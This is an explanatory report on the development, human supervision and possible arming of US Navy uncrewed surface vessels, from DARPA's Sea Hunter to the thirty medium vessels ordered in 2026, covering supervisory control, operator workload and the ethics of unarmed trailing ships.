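# Human Supervision and Arming of American Uncrewed Warships since DARPA's Sea Hunter

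## The uncrewed ships and the programs behind them

An uncrewed surface vessel, or USV, is a boat or ship that operates on the surface with nobody aboard. Official documents usually use the term "unmanned". The United States Navy owns small USVs about the size of a speedboat or jet ski. Since 2016 it has also experimented with ships large enough to leave a pier and cross an ocean by themselves. These larger ships could carry missiles or mines, and the person who ordered them to fire would be somewhere else.

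Three government bodies began developing the ships. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) produced the first, Sea Hunter, and later a second design, Defiant. The Office of Naval Research, which runs the Navy's science programs, paid for Sea Hunter's sister ship, Seahawk. The Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon body that looks for new uses for equipment already available to the military, started a separate group of ships called Ghost Fleet Overlord. The Navy learned from all of these ships before it ordered thirty new vessels in September 2026.

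### Sea Hunter and Seahawk

DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for speculative research, pays companies and universities to build something once and show that it works. Another part of the military must then decide whether to adopt it. According to TWZ's *Navy's Sea Hunter Drone Ship Is Getting A New Owner, New Abilities*, work on Sea Hunter began in 2010 under a program called Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel, or ACTUV.

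The target was the diesel-electric submarine, which is cheap to build and very quiet. Following one for weeks occupies a crewed warship that costs far more than the submarine. DARPA proposed using an uncrewed ship instead. After another sensor detected a possible submarine, the ship would hurry to the spot, confirm the contact with its own sonar, and openly follow close behind for longer than the submarine could remain at sea. It would carry no weapons, so other ships or aircraft would have to carry out any attack. Trailing would be useful even without an attack, because a submarine loses much of its value once the other side knows where it is.

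Leidos led the team that built Sea Hunter, and DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, christened the ship in Portland, Oregon, on 7 April 2016. It is a trimaran (a narrow central hull with an outrigger on each side), 132 feet long, and displaces about 145 tons at full load. It can reach 27 knots. At 12 knots it can travel about 10,000 nautical miles without refueling, enough to go from San Diego to Guam and then back to Hawaii. Software steers the ship, while a person elsewhere sets the mission and occasionally intervenes.

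From the start, Sea Hunter's sponsors had uses in mind beyond trailing submarines. At the christening, program manager Scott Littlefield described the ship as a truck that could carry more payload over greater distances than anything else (DARPA, 2016). Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, spoke of "a human-machine collaborative battle fleet". In August 2017, testers took Sea Hunter to sea with equipment for countering mines.

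The Office of Naval Research agreed in 2014 to share the cost of testing and took over the ship in January 2018. In DARPA's *ACTUV "Sea Hunter" Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018), Fred Kennedy, who headed the DARPA office responsible, said the military had talked of replacing the kings and queens on its maritime chessboard with many pawns, and that this was a first step. A pawn in this sense could be an unarmed scout or a missile carrier, and the Navy's later plans moved some way toward missile carriers.

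By the time of the transfer, the Office of Naval Research had already ordered a sister ship under a $35.5 million contract awarded in December 2017, according to Shephard Media's *USN receives Seahawk unmanned vessel*. Leidos first named the ship Sea Hunter II and delivered it as Seahawk in April 2021. It has the same displacement and type of trimaran hull as Sea Hunter. Both ships are based in San Diego, and the Navy long treated them as experiments. The Navy's fact sheet *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025) still described them as prototypes for working out how to use such vessels and fit them into the fleet. In January 2026 the Navy announced that it would start using the pair operationally. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* reported a plan to send Seahawk out with the carrier Theodore Roosevelt. Seck's *US Navy wants more visible role for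 drone boats as one deploys* (2026) reported that a first deployment was under way by late October.

### Defiant

DARPA's second line of work began from a complaint about ships like Sea Hunter, which sail without a crew but still let people aboard. Every space where a person can stand, walk or sleep takes up room and adds expense. During its early trials, Sea Hunter carried a removable control station for the people on board. Some jobs still require people. When the destroyer Chafee refueled Seahawk at sea in September 2026, sailors had to board the smaller ship, as Barrett reported in *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* (2026).

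The No Manning Required Ship program, NOMARS, removed those spaces from the design. DARPA's *NOMARS* gives the aim as a ship with "no provision, allowance, or expectation for humans on board". The result is USX-1 Defiant, which DARPA christened in Everett, Washington, on 11 August 2025. Defiant is 180 feet long and weighs 240 metric tons before fuel and cargo. It is much larger than Sea Hunter, though the Navy puts both in its medium class. DARPA (2025) expected it to become the Navy's first purely autonomous medium vessel, since the earlier ones are hybrids that can also carry people.

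Defiant is therefore not a descendant of Sea Hunter in the way that Seahawk is. The Navy's Unmanned Maritime Systems Program Office, which already ran Sea Hunter and Seahawk, planned to receive Defiant in fiscal year 2026. The handover seems to have been delayed beyond the end of that year on 30 September 2026. In late November, the boat company Arc announced a contract to supply the ship's electrical systems and advise DARPA during their installation. The announcement, Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), still describes Defiant as a DARPA demonstrator.

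### The Overlord ships

This report includes the Overlord ships, which did not come from DARPA, because one of them fired a missile before any DARPA ship did and because the Navy used them to prepare for its larger armed vessels.

The Strategic Capabilities Office converted existing commercial ships to run automatically. The first two were Ranger and Nomad, and Mariner and Vanguard followed. Although they are called uncrewed, the ships have usually sailed with about half a dozen people aboard who could take over by hand. In September 2021 the Pentagon released video of an SM-6, a missile that can hit aircraft, other missiles and ships, leaving a modular launcher on Ranger's deck. Mariner later received a version of Aegis, the combat system that Navy destroyers use to track targets and direct their missiles. The Navy sold Nomad in 2024, and it went back to commercial work.

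### From LUSV and MUSV to MASC

While the prototypes sailed, the Navy planned two classes to follow them. The Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, or LUSV, was to be mainly an adjunct magazine, a ship that carries extra missiles for people elsewhere to fire. The Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel, or MUSV, was to carry mainly sensors and electronic equipment. Very roughly, the LUSV drew on the Overlord ships and the MUSV on Sea Hunter. The Navy asked industry for MUSV designs, and the Naval Sea Systems Command, NAVSEA, paid six firms to study the LUSV. Despite the class names, the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, treats both classes as "large" because both would sail directly from a pier rather than from the deck of a crewed warship.

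In July 2025 the Navy merged the two programs into the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC). It had previously specified a small ship for sensors and a large one for missiles. It now asked for hulls that could carry standard shipping containers, whose contents would determine each ship's role. The request covered a baseline vessel, one with more capacity and one for a single payload, and it specified load, range and speed but no fixed length or weight. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy's budget papers assigned the first MASC vessels scouting, targeting and information work, while NAVSEA's own announcement also listed attacks on ships and on land.

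In a December 2025 law, Congress barred the Navy from contracting for the first MASC vessels until the Secretary of the Navy certified that they would be purpose-built to run without any support systems for people. Defiant was the obvious model for such a ship.

The Navy cancelled MASC on 26 March 2026, before anything was built, and opened what it called a marketplace, the MUSV Family of Systems. Rebecca Gassler, the official in charge of buying the Navy's robotic systems, told reporters that companies had already built enough boats and software with their own money to make another round of prototypes unnecessary. She said in TWZ's *Navy's Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* that the change would save about a year. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee the next month, Gassler and Trinque (2026) said that a company that passed a test at sea could receive a production contract without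 further competition. They also left open the option of having the contractor own the ships and operate them for the Navy.

Most of the requirements carried over from the baseline MASC design. A vessel had to travel at least 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with a load of 25 metric tons, and its deck had to take forty-foot containers.

### The order of September 2026

Seven companies went on to the sea tests over the summer. On 29 September the Navy chose three of them and ordered ten vessels from each, at an average of $40 million per vessel, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). The total is about $1.2 billion of the roughly $2.1 billion that Congress provided for medium vessels in 2025. The three companies are Galliano Marine Services; HII, the large military shipbuilder, whose design is named ROMULUS; and Saronic Technologies, whose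 design is named Marauder. The first ships are due by the end of September 2027.

Leidos was among the companies that completed the tests but did not get a production order, as Ceder noted in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M per* (2026). Although Leidos built Sea Hunter, it will not build the thirty new ships. Their connection to Sea Hunter is limited to the Navy program it started and the requirements the Navy wrote after years of sailing it.

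The ships' payloads are less certain than their cost. Gassler had said in March that the particular missions were classified. The Chief of Naval Operations, the service's senior officer, called the new ships a platform for "rapidly integrating new sensors, weapons, and other mission payloads". The order is best read as a purchase of thirty hulls that the Navy could arm, and not yet as a purchase of missile ships.

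| Vessel | Origin | Size | Armed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Hunter | DARPA's ACTUV program; christened 2016 | 132 feet, 145 tons at full load | Built without weapons |
| Seahawk | Office of Naval Research; delivered 2021 | 145 tons, same type of hull | No weapon announced |
| Defiant | DARPA's NOMARS program; christened 2025 | 180 feet, 240 metric tons unloaded | Built without weapons |
| Ranger | Strategic Capabilities Office's Overlord program | Prototype for the large class | Yes: test launch of an SM-6, made public in 2021 |
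| Thirty new MUSVs | Company designs; ordered September 2026 | Must carry at least 25 metric tons | Not yet delivered; containers could hold weapons |

### Loops and launch cells

Arguments about arming these ships rely on a few terms that people often use loosely. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot carry out a given action until a person approves it. For example, an officer on a destroyer is in the loop if a nearby uncrewed ship keeps its Tomahawk cruise missile launcher locked until the officer approves each particular launch.

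A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that many Navy warships carry against incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode, finding a target and opening fire unless a sailor stops it. An uncrewed ship can steer itself under the same kind of supervision. The Navy listed an emergency stop as a desirable feature of its new medium vessels, which would let a distant operator shut down the engines and leave the ship adrift.

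Both terms describe a person's relation to one action, not to a whole ship. The same vessel could have a human on the loop for its course and in the loop for its missiles. An official's statement that a person will always be "in the loop" means little unless it is clear which action the person must approve.

A *vertical launch cell* is an upright compartment that holds and fires a missile. Navy destroyers have rows of these cells set into the deck, in a system called the Mk 41, and planners count a fleet's firepower in cells much as they once counted guns. An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer, the Navy's standard type, has at least 90. The Mk 70 launcher fits four cells of the same family into a shipping container and can fire either the SM-6 or the Tomahawk. A press report quoted by the Congressional Research Service said this was almost certainly the weapon the Navy had in mind for MASC. An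 uncrewed ship with one such container would carry four large missiles, so matching the cells of a single destroyer would take more than twenty of these ships.

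## Supervising a ship from far away with little contact

DARPA called the way people would run Sea Hunter *sparse remote supervisory control*. The fullest early description dates from October 2010, when the agency hired QinetiQ for the first phase of the program. A supervisor on shore would give the ship high-level objectives and check its performance over an intermittent long-distance link, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned surface vessel able to track quiet enemy submarines* (2010). A year later, DARPA's *ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) Phases 2 through 4* (2011) invited companies to bid for the remaining phases. One of its three objectives was to show that a naval vessel could deploy by itself under this kind of control.

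The supervisor could stay in the background only if software did most of a crew's work. According to *ACTUV*, DARPA's web page for the program, the software had to follow the laws and customs of safe navigation and keep the ship's systems running, alone, for months at a time and over thousands of kilometers. It also had to cope with "an intelligent adversary", which for Sea Hunter meant a submarine captain trying to get away.

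In a photo caption for the christening, DARPA (2016) promised that the ship would remain "under human supervision at all times". Nobody can watch the ship constantly over an intermittent link, so "supervision" presumably means that somebody is always responsible for the ship and can send it orders whenever the link is up.

A fishing boat crossing the ship's path illustrates how sparse supervision differs from other kinds of control. Under remote piloting, a distant person sees the boat on a screen and turns the ship. A ship on a pre-programmed route keeps going unless its programmers foresaw the encounter and scripted a response. Under sparse supervision, software detects the boat, works out which vessel must give way and changes course if necessary. The supervisor may hear about it later or not at all. A fully autonomous ship, in the strongest sense, would avoid the boat in the same way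 but could also choose its own next mission, which Sea Hunter could not do.

Official documents often use "fully autonomous" in a weaker sense. The Naval Research Advisory Committee's *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012) calls a system automated if it follows a script, however complex, and autonomous if it makes some choices itself to reach goals that someone else has set. By that test, the report counts ocean gliders as fully autonomous. These are simple underwater instruments that collect data for long periods with almost no help. Calling a ship fully autonomous may therefore mean only that it can finish an assigned job alone.

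### One voyage, step by step

The day before the christening, Littlefield, the program manager, described a mission to reporters on a call transcribed in DARPA's *ACTUV Christening Embargoed Media Roundtable* (2016). In his account, a person picks a place in the ocean and tells the ship to go there and wait, and software then plots the route. DARPA designed the ship around a notional 70-day mission that included the trip out, a wait, the pursuit of a submarine and the trip home.

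On the way, the software uses two main radars and a smaller one to look for other vessels, and it picks up the identification signals that larger ships broadcast. For each vessel, it calculates from the geometry whether Sea Hunter must give way or hold its course under the international collision regulations (COLREGS). The type of vessel also matters because a ship under power must usually keep clear of one under sail, but radar is poor at telling them apart. DARPA's *Wanted* (2015) called radar a "90 percent solution" for detecting ships and asked companies for cameras and software that could classify them. That work was still going on when Littlefield spoke.

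When the ship reaches the waiting point, it circles or drifts there until a person gives it a mission, such as going to a second point and searching for a submarine. If its sonar finds one, the ship starts to follow it and reports the contact. It needs no further approval to follow, because the search order covers that step, but any change of mission requires a human command. While the link works, a person is in the loop for the choice of mission and on the loop for the steering, but during an outage nobody can stop a bad turn.

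Some events on the voyage require a human response. Officers on passing ships often agree by radio on who will go where, and DARPA decided against building what Littlefield called "a Siri-like artificial voice". Sea Hunter instead relays the call by satellite to its operator, who answers from wherever they are. An attempt to board the ship would also require a human response. The collision-avoidance software would steer away from anyone who came too close, and supervisors could watch through the onboard cameras and send crewed ships or aircraft if any were near.

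The supervisor can intervene by ordering a new mission or by steering the ship remotely, which DARPA kept as a backup. For the first tests, the operator worked at a shore station. Littlefield wanted the option of putting the operator on a nearby crewed ship, which could reach Sea Hunter by line-of-sight radio.

Breaking Defense, paraphrasing Littlefield, contrasted the arrangement with the Predator, an armed drone aircraft that a pilot on the ground flies by remote control. In the transcript, Littlefield makes the same point without naming an aircraft, saying that a human is still in control but "is not joy-sticking the vessel around". The contrast applies to steering but not to weapons, because the Predator carried missiles and Sea Hunter had none.

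During the early trials, a qualified operator at the removable control station could take manual control if the software did something unexpected. Littlefield compared this to Google's self-driving cars, which still had a person in the driver's seat after more than a million miles. The precaution was partly due to the ship's limited hearing. COLREGS require a lookout by sight and hearing, but AFCEA's *DARPA Christens New Sea Robot Vessel Sea Hunter* reported that the ship could not yet recognize the bells, whistles and gongs that vessels sound in fog. Dillow (2016) reported in *Inside the Navy's New Autonomous Sub-Hunting Warship* that the crew would leave once the system had proved reliable. Because the first trials had a backup operator, they were a weaker test than trials without a crew would be.

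### Why the link was sparse

Littlefield told Aitoro (2017), in *DARPA's Scott Littlefield Shares the Latest on Drones at Sea*, that the ship had to operate safely without constant communication with an operator. One reason is that a person steering from a distance needs a continuous picture of the ship's surroundings, and a satellite link may be too narrow or too slow to carry it. SBIR, the federal program that funds research by small companies, described the same difficulty with remotely operated vehicles in general. A delay on the link can make a sensible command unsafe by the time it arrives, and the danger grows as the operator sends commands more often. But an order to go to a certain point and wait there is still a good order if it arrives a minute late.

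An enemy can also jam the link. The Naval Research Advisory Committee listed "unreliable or contested communications" first among the reasons naval systems would need autonomy, and delay second.

Radio transmissions can also give away a ship's position. *Command and Control, Computers and Communications*, a Navy list of research aims, includes making communications harder to detect and warns users not to expect smartphone-like service from "sparse, intermittent" military networks. Littlefield did not mention detection on the press call. Detection probably mattered less for Sea Hunter, whose job was to follow a submarine openly, than for a missile-carrying ship that an enemy wanted to find and sink.

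Continuous remote control would also require a large staff. Military drones of the period needed constant control by a pilot and a sensor operator, each with numerous analysts in support, according to Defense Media Network. At the christening, Robert Work asked the audience to imagine fifty ships like Sea Hunter under one flotilla commander (Pellerin 2016). If each ship needed a pilot and a sensor operator at all hours, the fifty would require 100 people on duty at a time, or 300 across three eight-hour shifts. Work also expected such a ship to cost $15,000 to $20,000 a day to run, against $700,000 for a destroyer, and savings on that scale depend on one person supervising several ships.

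The advisory committee wanted a single operator to command several vehicles, which it said was not typical in 2012. But it warned that uncrewed systems do not necessarily reduce the number of people needed.

### How many ships can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate for this, called *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. *Interaction time* is how long the person must then spend on it to put things right. (Olsen and Goodrich preferred the broader term "interaction effort", since much of the work is thinking, but they treated time as the usual measure.) The estimate is:

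fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The added 1 stands for the robot that the person is dealing with at that moment, while the others run by themselves.

If each ship needs 5 minutes of attention after every 55 minutes alone, one supervisor can handle at most 12 ships. Dividing 55 by 5 and adding 1 gives this number, as does dividing the full 60 minutes by 5.

If every ship enters a crowded strait and needs 5 minutes of attention after every 10 alone, the estimate falls from twelve ships to three. If only one ship is in the strait, it takes 20 minutes of each hour. The remaining 40 minutes are enough for eight ships on the open ocean, so the supervisor can manage nine in total. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

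Olsen and Goodrich used a similar example, in which a robot finds its way among trees and rocks. Packing the obstacles more densely shortened the neglect time, but enlarging the area did not, provided the obstacles were no closer together. For a ship, this means that the length of an ocean crossing matters less than the traffic along the way, and that a long voyage in light traffic is weak evidence about a short one in heavy traffic.

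The formula assumes that every ship is alike, that the operator deals with them one at a time, and that calls for attention are spaced so that no ship has to wait while the operator helps another. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme considered two kinds of delay that the basic formula leaves out. *Switching time* is the time the operator takes to work out which vehicle to attend to next, and *waiting time* is the time a vehicle spends performing badly before its turn comes. If switching adds one minute to each five-minute intervention, the estimate for the open ocean drops from 12 to about 10.

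Crandall and colleagues still assumed that the vehicles work independently, but ships in one flotilla often would not. A storm, a fishing fleet or an enemy jammer could disrupt all of them within the same few minutes. An average taken over quiet hours gives little information about those minutes, when a commander would most want the supervisor's attention.

In experiments, one operator has handled fewer robots than the more hopeful plans assume. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the equation with people directing simulated robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the gains leveled off at about eight robots in a search task, and that the limit depends heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded between eight and twelve. To get past that limit, it proposes sending one command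 to many robots at once, which cuts the time spent on each. That might suit fifty ships moving together, but it would help less if each ship met a different problem.

The standard calculation also gives too high a number. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found this by comparing the two most common models with the results of a user study. It traced the error to neglect time, which mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long the person believes it can. The robot's ability sets only an upper limit. In the ocean example, a nervous supervisor who checks each ship after 25 minutes instead of 55 can handle six ships, not twelve, even though the ships are the same. An overconfident supervisor who waits 90 minutes leaves the ship below standard for the last 35.

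### Trust and attention

Olsen and Goodrich had already noticed that people who distrust a robot step in sooner. *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control* (Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues, 2013) sets out two terms from automation research for the opposite problem, too much trust. *Complacency* means failing to notice that the automation has gone wrong. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice blindly, or doing nothing until the machine signals for help. Sparse supervision seems to invite automation bias, because much of the supervisor's job is waiting for the ship to signal.

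Putting a person in charge of good software does not always improve the result. Lange and colleagues cite a 1984 study of psychological diagnosis in which automated systems alone consistently did better than clinicians. Decisions became less accurate when clinicians used the systems as an aid. A clinic is very different from a ship's control room, but the finding is evidence against the assumption that a human check can only make a system safer.

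For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed systems about how people monitor these systems and step in when something goes wrong. The first group included one maritime specialist and five people from a military test site, and the next had thirteen from a commercial drone maker. Cook and Smallman found that existing displays did not meet even current operators' needs. They noted that vehicles would improve greatly, while supervisors' attention and memory would remain as limited as before. They also noted that an earlier attempt to have one operator control several Predators had limited success. They warned that adding software to watch the other software gives the supervisor one more thing to monitor.

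Field trials with ground robots support part of this. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team of underground exploration robots whose designers expected them to need very little human help. At the first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects in the wrong places. The designers then added ways for a person to step in quickly, including a joystick. In *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022), a software assistant meant that a lone supervisor did not have to remember every task, but the supervisor also had to attend to the assistant. Each added robot lengthened the supervisor's task list, and the arrangement did not scale well. Mistakes in both trials could do little harm. The trials suggest that designers tend to find out how much supervision a system needs after they have built it.

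It is hard to return to a ship after hours of looking elsewhere. *FleetScape* (2026), in reviewing work on drone fleets, explains that researchers divide *situational awareness* into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A supervisor who opens the display for a ship in trouble might immediately see a dozen fishing boats, but take longer to grasp that their nets block the route, and longer still to judge where the boats will be in twenty minutes. *FleetScape* notes that larger fleets can add to an operator's workload and weaken this awareness, especially when the information is split among separate camera feeds, data panels and maps. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) uses the term "out-of-the-loop performance problem" for what happens when operators lose engagement,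 awareness and trust, and says there was little research on it for teams of robots.

It is therefore uncertain how long a ship's supervisor would need to recover that awareness. Cook and Smallman collected expert opinion and did not time anyone. If the supervisor needs ten minutes to understand the scene before starting five minutes of useful work, each intervention takes fifteen minutes, and the fan-out estimate for the open ocean falls from twelve ships to fewer than five. In an emergency, the ten-minute delay could matter more than the average, because the ship might collide before the supervisor understands the scene. It is also uncertain how well a supervisor would stay alert through weeks in which almost nothing happens. Sea Hunter's 70-day mission would test that far more severely than a short laboratory exercise with simulated robots.

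### Commanding machines that learn

Lange and colleagues, two of whom worked at a Navy research center, used "sparse supervisory control" somewhat differently from DARPA. They meant a few people directing many vehicles, which they considered almost the same as military command. A commander sets objectives, watches progress and adjusts the plan, whether the units under command are human crews or machines.

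The resemblance does not extend to trust. Commanders can usually recognize what a human crew is doing because they share its language and training, but they share neither with software that has learned its own tactics. Lange and colleagues nevertheless thought that uncrewed systems would have to learn, because designers cannot foresee every situation and an enemy can exploit predictable behavior.

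In a simulation, seven uncrewed vehicles patrolled a square area while threats appeared at random along its four edges. Tactics that the software had learned did about as well as a fixed search pattern written by people. When the threats came from only two sides, the learned tactics did significantly better. With eleven vehicles instead of seven, the learned tactics missed no threats, while the fixed pattern did not improve significantly.

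The researchers themselves found the learned behavior hard to interpret. A supervisor who cannot tell whether a strange maneuver is clever or faulty may interrupt a good one or let a bad one continue. Lange and colleagues suggested training the software to imitate a human first and then letting it improve through practice, so that its habits stay recognizable. They also suggested dividing the software into layers, some that learn and some that follow fixed rules. Both ideas are plausible, but the patrol experiment counted missed threats and involved no human supervisors. It supports the claim that learned tactics can work better, but it did not test whether a commander could tell when to trust them.

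### Permission to steer and permission to fire

Sea Hunter later sailed autonomously from San Diego to Hawaii and back, and Seapower's *DARPA Director Praises Sea Hunter* called it the first ship to do so. The voyage is good evidence that software can steer a ship across an ocean, but it has no bearing on whether software should choose a target. In the same article, Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, said a human should make the lethal decision. The Naval Research Advisory Committee had found in 2012 that naval officials had no common view of how much an armed uncrewed system should do by itself.

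Permission to navigate unsupervised does not include permission to fire. A supervisor who lets software steer accepts many small course changes in advance. Written rules govern most of them, and a later turn can correct many of the mistakes. A missile launch is a single act that nobody can undo once the missile has hit. A neglect time of 55 minutes, measured on a ship's steering, therefore does not show how long a person could safely ignore its weapons.

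Sea Hunter came closest to the decisions that precede an attack when it trailed a submarine. Its software could classify a sonar contact as a submarine and start following it without human approval. If the contact turned out to be a whale, the ship would waste some fuel. On an armed ship, the same judgment could be the first step toward an attack, but neither an order to search nor a broken communications link would by itself authorize that attack. A ship that loses communication can reasonably continue on its last orders, but it may fire only if someone with the authority to permit it has done so separately.

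## Why Sea Hunter was unarmed and what officials said about arming it

DARPA and the Navy seem never to have published a decision to leave weapons off Sea Hunter, or a reason for doing so. The task DARPA set did not include weapons. From the first contract in 2010, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported, the agency wanted a ship that could keep a "continuous overt trail" on a submarine. The program had three goals, none of which required weapons: a hull designed on the premise that nobody would ever step aboard, software for long voyages with little supervision, and sensors that could keep track of the quietest submarines.

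The clearest statements about weapons came from reporters. AFCEA reported that Sea Hunter "is not designed to carry weapons". Dillow wrote that it would carry none, but that Pentagon officials acknowledged later autonomous warships might. Neither quoted an official explaining why. On DARPA's press call the day before the christening, nobody asked about weapons and Littlefield did not mention them. When Phil Stewart of Reuters asked what payloads the ship might carry, Littlefield named sonar and minesweeping gear. Breaking Defense wrote that Littlefield "stuck to sensors", but that arming the ship was certainly possible.

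### Reasons given and reasons inferred

The best-supported explanation for the lack of weapons is that Sea Hunter was an experiment. DARPA called it a "technology demonstration vessel", and Littlefield told reporters that two years of tests would help the Navy decide whether to go beyond a prototyping program and buy such ships. A missile launch would have added little to the tests, which Dillow understood as a trial of the onboard technology, especially navigation, and not of the ship's readiness for war.

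A demonstrator can still carry weapons if someone wants to test them. Testers also added equipment to Sea Hunter that was unrelated to its original way of following submarines. Besides the mine countermeasures gear, DARPA (2018) listed a September 2016 test with TALONS, a towed rig. It lifted sensors to between 150 and 1,500 feet, according to Defense One's *Navy sub-hunting drone ship goes on offense* (2017).

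Officials also said that the ship had to sail safely before it did anything more ambitious. In an interview on the way to the christening, Work said that wider use would depend on the ship's range, its running costs and proof that it was "safe to operate" (Pellerin, 2016, *Work: Robot Warship Demonstrates Advances in Autonomy, Human-Machine Collaboration*). Prabhakar, DARPA's director, expected the ship to do "very simple things" at first, such as trailing a quiet submarine or clearing mines.

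Captain Jon Rucker, who managed the Navy's uncrewed maritime programs, came closer than any other official to applying this to weapons. In January 2017, while describing possible additions to Sea Hunter, including weapons, he said that the sky was the limit, but that "before we even get to that" the Navy needed a system that was better at steering itself. That is a reason to delay arming the ship rather than to leave it unarmed permanently.

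Other explanations are plausible, but no official seems to have offered them. Somebody might capture an uncrewed ship, and missiles would make it more valuable to the captor. When a questioner on the press call asked what would stop an adversary from stealing Sea Hunter, Littlefield replied that a finished version would have no controls for an intruder to use. Boarders could more easily disable the ship than drive it to a foreign port. Some people also feared that hackers could take control, according to the Associated Press' *Move over drones, driverless cars* (2016). Littlefield did not know of any protection on Sea Hunter beyond what the rest of the Defense Department used. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, also exempted unarmed platforms from review.

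Technical difficulty is a weaker explanation. Warrior Maven saw "no technical reason" why Sea Hunter could not carry weapons, and Littlefield stressed that the ship had the space, carrying capacity and electric power for many kinds of equipment. The Navy also had no general rule against arming uncrewed vessels. *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) reports that the Navy tested a small boat, Spartan Scout, with machine guns as early as 2002 and fired missiles from it in 2012. Sea Hunter most likely had no weapons because its program did not need any and nobody with the money to change the program asked for them.

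### Following a submarine as a military act

The submarines DARPA had in mind were numerous and could get close to American ships. Government Executive's *Defense Christens First Robot Ghost Ship* (2016) counted 53 diesel attack submarines in China's navy and 17 in Iran's, each costing $200 million to $300 million. In 2006 a Chinese submarine surfaced five miles from the carrier Kitty Hawk. In October 2015 another trailed the carrier Ronald Reagan off Japan and simulated a missile attack on it. Neither submarine fired, but both incidents alarmed American officials, who knew from experience that a vessel can threaten another by following it.

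Continuous trailing matters because a submarine's last known position soon becomes useless. If searchers lose a submarine moving at only 5 knots, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square nautical miles after one hour, and about 2,800 after six. Sea Hunter was supposed to prevent this by staying with the submarine. DARPA wanted the ship to have more speed and endurance than any diesel-electric submarine, so that the submarine could not outrun it or wait for it to leave.

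A submarine can hear Sea Hunter's sonar pulses, so its captain would know that somebody was following it and reporting its position. In peacetime, that might be enough. Defense One described a plan to follow submarines for months if necessary, to keep them away from strategically vital areas. A diesel-electric submarine also has to come near the surface regularly to run its engines and recharge its batteries, which is much more dangerous with an enemy ship alongside.

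In wartime, a destroyer or aircraft would use the same reports to find where to attack. Sea Hunter would then be carrying out the early steps of what military planners call a *kill chain*, the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. The trail could turn from surveillance into the start of an attack without Sea Hunter doing anything differently.

The submarine might attack Sea Hunter first. Littlefield pointed out that Sea Hunter, as government property, had sovereign immunity, the legal protection given to a state's own ships, and that attacking it would be a "provocative act". But Littlefield also said that in an all-out war it would be acceptable to lose some of these ships if that reduced the threat to crewed ones. Planners may therefore send them where they would hesitate to send sailors. Sparrow and Lucas, two philosophers who write about military ethics, argue that this makes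 a country more suspicious of uncrewed vessels that enter its waters. Sinking one kills nobody, which could make a rival more tempted to do it, but could also make it easier for both governments to let the matter drop.

### Does "unarmed" settle the ethical question?

Because Sea Hunter carried no weapons, no software fault could make it launch a missile, and no supervisor could fire one from it through inattention. Any attack had to come from somewhere else, normally from a ship or aircraft with people in charge of its weapons. This difference matters a lot to anyone mainly worried about a machine killing by mistake.

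The attackers would still depend on Sea Hunter to identify what it was following. An aircraft crew that dropped a torpedo at the reported position might have little chance to check. Sparrow and Lucas think that telling military targets from civilian ones should be easier in submarine hunting than almost anywhere else, because there are few civilian submarines and most of them work around oil rigs and undersea cables. But they also point out that a warship may belong to a neutral country, and identifying its owner can require judging where it has been and how it is behaving. If Sea Hunter got that wrong and a human commander accepted the identification, a person would have decided to kill because of a machine's error.

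Leaving a ship unarmed does not guarantee that a person will decide whether to attack what it detects. Sparrow and Lucas describe a possible future defense in which networks of sensors send targeting information directly to armed underwater robots. They cite the CAPTOR mine, in use since 1979, which listens for a submarine and releases a torpedo at it without human input at the time. An unarmed ship like Sea Hunter could serve as the sensor in such a network, and nobody might approve the attack. DARPA did not propose this. In Littlefield's account, the ship reported to a human operator, and that arrangement, more than the lack of weapons, kept a person involved between the sonar contact and any torpedo launch.

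Sea Hunter's technology also had obvious uses on an armed ship. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* lists a mobile platform and sensors to examine its surroundings among the core elements of an autonomous weapon. Sea Hunter had both, along with software that could classify a contact and pursue it. Sparrow and Lucas expected its navigation and collision-avoidance systems to spread to many other vessels if the project succeeded. A civilian cargo ship's autopilot can also be useful on an armed ship, so this does not prove that DARPA was secretly building a weapon. But because the technology could be reused, a judgment about Sea Hunter in 2016 could not cover whatever the Navy later did with the project's results.

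### What Robert Work said

At the dockside ceremony on 7 April 2016, Work went well beyond the payloads that Littlefield had listed. He asked the audience to imagine Sea Hunter's successors as pickets, posted ahead of a fleet to watch for submarines, and as "wolf packs" that would hunt submarines together. He said they might also form mine warfare flotillas and "distributed anti-surface warfare action groups", meaning scattered groups of vessels that attack enemy ships. He also said it might be possible to put "a six-pack or a four-pack of missiles" on the ship.

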